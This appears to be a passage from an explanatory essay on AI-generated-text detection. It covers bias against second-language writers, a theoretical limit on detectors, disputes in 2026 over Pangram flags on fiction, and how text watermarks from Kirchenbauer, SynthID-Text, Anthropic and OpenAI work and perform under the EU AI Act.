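The companies say that the bias Liang and colleagues found is gone or nearly gone. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives a false positive rate of 0% on the same 91 TOEFL essays, which Pangram had kept out of its training data. It also gives 0% on 3,907 essays by second-language pupils in grades 8 to 12, and 0.09% on 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. The same report found that GPTZero's updated model of October 2023 still flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" counts as a pass. Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper describes the evidence of bias against autistic writers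 as still anecdotal.

Pangram's two larger sets are much better evidence than 91 essays, and the rates are so close to zero that any gap between groups must be small. But Pangram ran the tests itself and has a product to sell. The independent tests above don't settle the matter, because Jabarian and Imas had no second-language essays and Epoch AI did not break its results down by first language.

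The largest independent study covers only open detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and as a native-speaking editor had revised it. They came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three authors, and included academic manuscripts, application essays and some TOEFL practice. About 105,000 dated from 2018 to 2022, so the group treated every flag on those as a false positive. The rates for the unedited versions ran from one extreme to the other:

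| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (plain predictability) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE (a trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Park and colleagues put every detector's output on a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold of 0.5 for all of them, so some of the high rates may reflect a badly placed threshold. They tested no AI-written texts, so Binoculars could be poor at detecting them despite its near-zero rate. They also included no native writers, so the figures measure how often a detector flags this kind of writing but not whether it flags native writers less.

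The effect of editing is more informative because the author and content stay the same. If non-native phrasing triggered these detectors, a native speaker's corrections should lower the false positive rate. The corrections lowered it for MAGE but raised it by about six percentage points for Fast-DetectGPT, perhaps because editors replace unusual phrasing with more predictable English. The explanation that fit the TOEFL essays in 2023 therefore doesn't fit every detector, and proofreading may reduce a student's risk of being falsely flagged by one tool while increasing it with another.

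Mitchell and colleagues, who made DetectGPT, argued early on that their approach would avoid the bias against second-language writers. They pointed out that Liang and colleagues had not tested DetectGPT, and wrote that the bias "highlights the advantage of zero-shot detectors", which need no training examples, because such detectors work well on anything the suspected model generates. But catching AI text well doesn't show that a detector avoids mistaking human text for AI, which is the bias in question. A better argument is that DetectGPT doesn't count predictable wording in itself as a sign of AI, though Mitchell and colleagues didn't test this on English by second-language writers. The nearest large test is by Park and colleagues, who found that its successor, Fast-DetectGPT, had a false positive rate of 25%, which gives the argument little support.

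### Must detectors fail as models improve?

Some critics think that any success will be temporary. Language models learn to imitate human text, and a perfect imitation would leave nothing to detect. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It uses the total variation distance, TV, between human and AI text, treating each as a probability distribution over all possible texts. Take any set of texts and compare the chance that an AI text falls in it with the chance that a human text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can give. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem states that for every possible detector:

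AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof treats the texts that a detector flags at a given threshold as a set, so the detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. The best curve this limit allows starts at a true positive rate of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula.

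If TV is 0.5, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 51% of AI texts. If TV falls to 0.1, the AUROC can't exceed 0.595.

The theorem does not imply that TV will fall. Mitchell and colleagues replied that DetectGPT's AUROC stayed high even for the largest public models of the time, so TV may not be closely tied to a model's size or ability. They added that newer training methods could weaken this link further. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, for example, no longer aims purely to reproduce human text, and may produce a fluent style that few people write in.

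Their own results gave this mixed support. On Wikipedia paragraphs, DetectGPT's AUROC dropped from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for the much larger GPT-NeoX. A drop in one detector's score doesn't prove that the total variation distance fell, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the score, and a better detector might have come closer to it.

Later evidence favours the reply. The formula also gives the smallest TV consistent with an observed AUROC. Pangram's lowest AUROC in the Chicago study, 0.998 on restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash, implies a TV of at least about 0.93. A year later, Epoch AI found that text from far more capable models was still almost always detectable when the prompts were simple, so greater capability had not made the models write like people by default.

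But TV depends on both the model and how someone uses it. Asking a model to imitate a particular author moves its distribution of texts closer to that author's own, and detectors missed many more of these texts. TV between whole essays is also at least as large as TV between their opening sentences, because a detector can always ignore the rest, and this fits the weaker results on passages of under 50 words. Detectors could therefore stay reliable for years on long, carelessly prompted text while getting worse on short or deliberately disguised text.

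### The disputes of autumn 2026

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story, "The Blue Fighter". Within days, Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that the detector Pangram had flagged almost all of it as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, criticized the magazine for publishing without waiting for a fuller investigation, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026).

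The prize's trustees confirmed the award on 11 November, in a statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page. Their review included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and the story's first publisher, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and the trustees said that detection tools alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship. Drafts are much better evidence than a denial, but outsiders still can't be certain whether Pangram was wrong, because metadata can't rule out that someone typed in or reworked a chatbot's text, and the prize had a reputation to protect.

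If Pangram's claim of one error in 24,000 applied to stories like this one, its flag would be strong evidence that AI wrote the story. Even if AI had written only 1% of the stories Pangram checked, fewer than one in 200 of its flags would be wrong, assuming it caught nearly all the AI-written ones. The dispute is over whether the figure applies. Pangram's flag on a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had already caused a similar row, and the BBC reports that some African writers suspect such accusations fall mainly on writers who aren't white. None of the tests described above gives a separate error rate for African or Caribbean fiction.

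Relying on a low average error rate also means assuming that the user checks a whole text once. Freddie deBoer's *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (July 2026) described an accusation based on about 300 words of a writer's essay. Pangram classified the extract as 100% AI-written and the complete essay of about 5,000 words as 100% human-written, both with high confidence. When deBoer split the extract into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those as human too. An essay of that length has about 16 separate stretches of 300 words, so an accuser who tests them all has 16 chances of a false flag.

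Publishers now use Pangram to vet manuscripts, The Week reports, and some writers check their own work with it before submission and rewrite sentences to lower the score. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that it can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) also quotes Neil Clarke, the editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, who doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," Clarke said. Rejection without an accusation would spare writers a public scandal, but those falsely flagged could still lose work. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw believes she lost a book proposal because several detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. The client told NPR that the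 decision was based on experience and fit.

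## The case for watermarking, and what it leaves unsolved

The error rates of post-hoc detectors are measured on past texts and may not hold for a new writer. The main attraction of a text watermark is that whoever holds the key can calculate the false positive rate from how the mark works, without testing it on human writing.

### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known scheme. It adds four steps each time the model is about to produce a token:

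1. Combine a secret key with the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to label a share γ of the vocabulary "green" and the rest "red".
3. Add a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, then convert the scores into probabilities.
4. Draw the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the chance of the green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack" and "Obama" is red, it will still write "Obama" at least 93% of the time. The watermark therefore appears mainly where the model has several plausible next words.

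The detector doesn't need the model. Anyone with the key can recreate the green list for each position and count how many tokens are green. For a text of T tokens:

z = (green − γT) / √( Tγ(1 − γ) )

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the average for unmarked text. With a γ of 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 128, z is about 4, which unmarked text reaches only about 4 times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested watermarked 200-token news passages from a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and a threshold of z = 4 caught 98.4% of them.

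A person who doesn't know the key can't favour green tokens, so about half of their tokens will be green by chance, whether the prose is plain or ornate. The simple vocabulary that got TOEFL writers flagged in 2023 doesn't in itself raise the count. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) likewise argues that a watermark detector tests for a key rather than a style, so the finding about second-language writers doesn't transfer directly.

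The calculation treats the tokens as independent coin tosses, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green every time, so an essay that uses the name twenty times gets twenty green tokens from a single toss. A repetitive human text could therefore exceed the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once. Writers with a small vocabulary probably repeat more pairs, so a detector without this correction might bring back some of the old bias against them.

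Very predictable text causes the opposite error, a missed watermark. When the model has almost no choice of words, as in a line of code or a famous quotation, the key can have little influence on the output. Many of the misses in the news test were passages of human text that the model had reproduced from memory.

The formula is also an approximation. For 128 green tokens out of 200, an exact calculation gives a rate closer to 5 in 100,000 than to 4. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors using z produce more false positives in practice than the formula predicts. The difference here is small, but anyone who wants to accuse a student based on a calculated rate should use the exact calculation.

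### Whether failed detectors led to watermarking

Some evidence supports the common account that companies turned to watermarks because the detectors of 2023 had failed. Liang and colleagues, who found the bias against second-language writers, suggested watermarking as one alternative to detectors that rely on perplexity. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier, it said it was working on better methods.

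Watermarking was proposed before the detectors failed. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the company's approach to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, whose work on it at OpenAI was public before GPTZero existed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their watermarking method in January 2023, the same month that GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier appeared. Kirchenbauer's group wanted to counter fake news, election manipulation and cheating, and to keep machine-written text out of the data that trains future models. OpenAI was working on both watermarking and detection, with Aaronson involved in each, and when its classifier failed, only watermarking was left of the two.

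OpenAI still did not use its watermark after that failure. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company called the method "highly accurate" and said that it survived local changes to a text, but gave three reasons for hesitating. People could easily defeat the mark by reworking the whole text, the mark might stigmatize AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers, and even a low false positive rate produces many false positives across a large volume of text. At a rate of 4 in 100,000, a detector that checked a billion human-written texts would wrongly flag 40,000.

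Google has marked the output of the consumer versions of Gemini with its text watermark, SynthID-Text, since 2024, two years before European law required it. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the failure of post-hoc detectors probably strengthened an existing argument for watermarking, but it took legislation to get watermarks into their products.

### Marking under European law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for very short text, according to Information Age. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The code accepts watermarking as one technique and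 commits signatories to providing a means of detection.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced in August that every new Claude model would mark its text. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, and users can't turn it off. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which uses a tournament instead of a green list. At each step, the program draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities. It gives each a pseudorandom score based on the key and the preceding tokens, then runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. A detector with the key recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and checks whether their average is suspiciously high.

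The version of SynthID-Text that vendors report using does not change the probability of any single response. It only replaces the source of the random numbers used to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". Many users still objected that the watermark would make Claude's writing and code worse, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

Nemecek and colleagues tested that objection on two open models, because nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's text with and without the mark. On prose, the watermark changed average perplexity by 0.3%, no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers would. On code, one model's programs passed their tests about 3 percentage points less often with the mark, and the other's did no worse. The complaint about prose looks mistaken for this kind of watermark, though the test can't show how Anthropic has configured its own.

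OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain, which the company's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents as a response to the AI Act. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a combination of the green-list idea and Aaronson's method that lets the company set how much randomness the mark may use up. OpenAI said it would add the mark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can switch it on for some models, but it is off by default.

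By 3 December, the day after the transition period ended, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 of its models, including older ones. Text from six of them may not carry the mark reliably under some non-default settings. OpenAI plans to leave text outside the EU unmarked by default. An essay that a student in Ohio generates with Claude is therefore watermarked, while one generated with ChatGPT probably isn't.

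### How the two methods compare

Uchendu (2026), in *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models*, compared six research watermarks with two post-hoc detectors, Binoculars and the trained classifier MAGE. Six versions of the open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote motivational quotes and short stories. The quotes averaged 14 to 76 words, depending on the model and watermark, and the stories about 430 to 575.

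| Detector | AI-written quotes caught | AI-written stories caught |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark detectors (on text with their own mark) | mostly under 10% | mostly over 90% |
| Binoculars | 55–80% | 86–98% |
| MAGE | 86–98% | about 100% |

The watermarks' poor results on quotes are to be expected from the formula for z. Even a text whose tokens are all green needs at least 16 of them to reach a z of 4, and a model's output is rarely that close to all green. The methods' results were much closer on stories. When Uchendu altered the texts, most of the watermark detectors coped better with small changes to words, while MAGE coped better with complete rewording. Uchendu concluded that no detector was best in every situation.

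MAGE's near-perfect scores in Uchendu's comparison overstate its accuracy, because a machine had written every text in the test. A detector that labeled everything AI-written would have scored 100%. The comparison could not measure how often MAGE wrongly flags human writing, a mistake it made in the test by Park and colleagues.

One watermark detector made a similar mistake when tested on unmarked stories, flagging every one as marked for all three models that Uchendu checked. A calculated false positive rate holds only if the software works correctly, so a buyer should still ask to see the detector run on human writing.

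Commercial watermarks may perform differently, and the published figures vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own results for textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% at 400. It did substantially worse on mathematics. At the same false positive rate, Nemecek and colleagues caught only 39% of SynthID-Text passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. The AUROC for detecting SynthID-Text in code was about 0.56, barely better than guessing.

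Those two sets of results don't show that OpenAI's watermark is better than Anthropic's, because the models and texts differed and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector, although Google also distributes a trained one. Both sets fall well short of the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for 200 tokens at a far stricter threshold. Their scheme altered the model's preferences to strengthen the mark. The SynthID-Text version that Nemecek and colleagues tested avoids this to protect the quality of the text, which makes its mark fainter.

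OpenAI's figures can be applied to the example of a school that checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. The first two rows below assume that all 100 came from an OpenAI model that watermarks its text.

| The 100 AI-written essays | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, 200 tokens each | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| Unedited, 400 tokens each | 95 | 9 | 9% |
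| Unedited, 200 tokens each, half from unmarked models | 40 | 9 | 18% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17 | 9 | 35% |

At the same school, three in four flags from OpenAI's withdrawn classifier would have been wrong. The watermark does far better on unedited text, but no better than a post-hoc detector that catches 90% of AI essays with a 1% false positive rate. Most students who change a quarter of the words escape detection, while the nine honest students are still flagged.

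The school could ask for a stricter threshold. With a false positive rate of 4 in 100,000, it would wrongly flag an honest essay about once in every 28 such batches, but it would also miss more of the watermarked essays. Pangram claims almost the same rate without needing a watermark, but it bases that claim on tests of particular kinds of writing. The watermark's rate follows from the random choice of green tokens, so in principle it applies equally to a Zimbabwean short story and an American restaurant review. This is an advantage for writers whose work is unlike the samples that detector companies collect.

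### Unmarked models and private detectors

A watermark only helps identify text from models that add it. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the mark out, and plenty of older AI text was never marked. Anthropic's key can't detect ChatGPT's text either, because each company uses its own scheme and key. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

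A school that wanted to detect watermarked text from several companies' models would have to run several detectors. With five detectors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, an honest essay has about a 5% chance of triggering at least one. The school would wrongly flag about 44 of the 900 honest essays instead of nine. Post-hoc detectors make overlapping errors, but errors from unrelated watermark keys should be close to independent, so they would mostly fall on different students.

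Most teachers can't run any of these detectors yet. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, and has kept its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anthropic's is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that must check their own output. A university could apply, but an accused student has no obvious way to run the same check. Stellman (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of ordinary users in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

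Outsiders struggle to establish that a model has a watermark at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published watermark test on a Claude model that Anthropic said was watermarked. In the test, a model chooses between a few words after many different strings of digits, and the tester looks for preferences that a key could explain. The test found no such preferences in any of ten configurations. A redesigned version found a shift that was absent from two Claude models without a watermark, but the watermarked model had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic added watermarks to the other two models, one of them developed a shift of the same size with no refusals. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but the method is still far from being a check that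 a student could use at a hearing.

Nemecek and colleagues argue that this dependence on the companies is the main failure, more than any weakness in the watermarks. The company sets the threshold, decides who may use the detector and settles disputes about its results. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing about the user, but a company could identify customers by giving each a different key, and no outside test could rule this out. Nemecek and colleagues call for independent audits, published error rates and a way to contest results without relying on the company alone. They also point to schemes that let anyone check for a mark without being able to forge it, so the secrecy is partly the company's choice.

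### Help with writing

Even a correct detection doesn't settle who wrote a text. Anthropic says that a mark can only show that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a student asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, almost every word remains the student's own, and the few changes may leave a mark too faint to detect, though Anthropic warns on its help page that proofread text can carry the mark. A translation by Claude always carries it, because Claude chooses every word.

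The calculated false positive rate applies only to text with no watermark. It doesn't cover partly marked text, such as an essay that a person wrote and a model revised. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed text, and none from a company at the scale of actual use.

Watermarking may put second-language writers at a disadvantage too. A student who drafts an essay in Mandarin and has Claude translate it will hand in marked text, and so may one who asks for help with awkward English. A fluent classmate with the same ideas needs that help less. The detector would be right about both students, but a teacher who treated the mark as proof of cheating would mostly accuse second-language writers. OpenAI raised this risk in 2024, when it was still deciding whether to release its watermark. A university can reduce the risk by stating which kinds of AI help it allows and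 by asking students with marked essays how they used Claude or ChatGPT.
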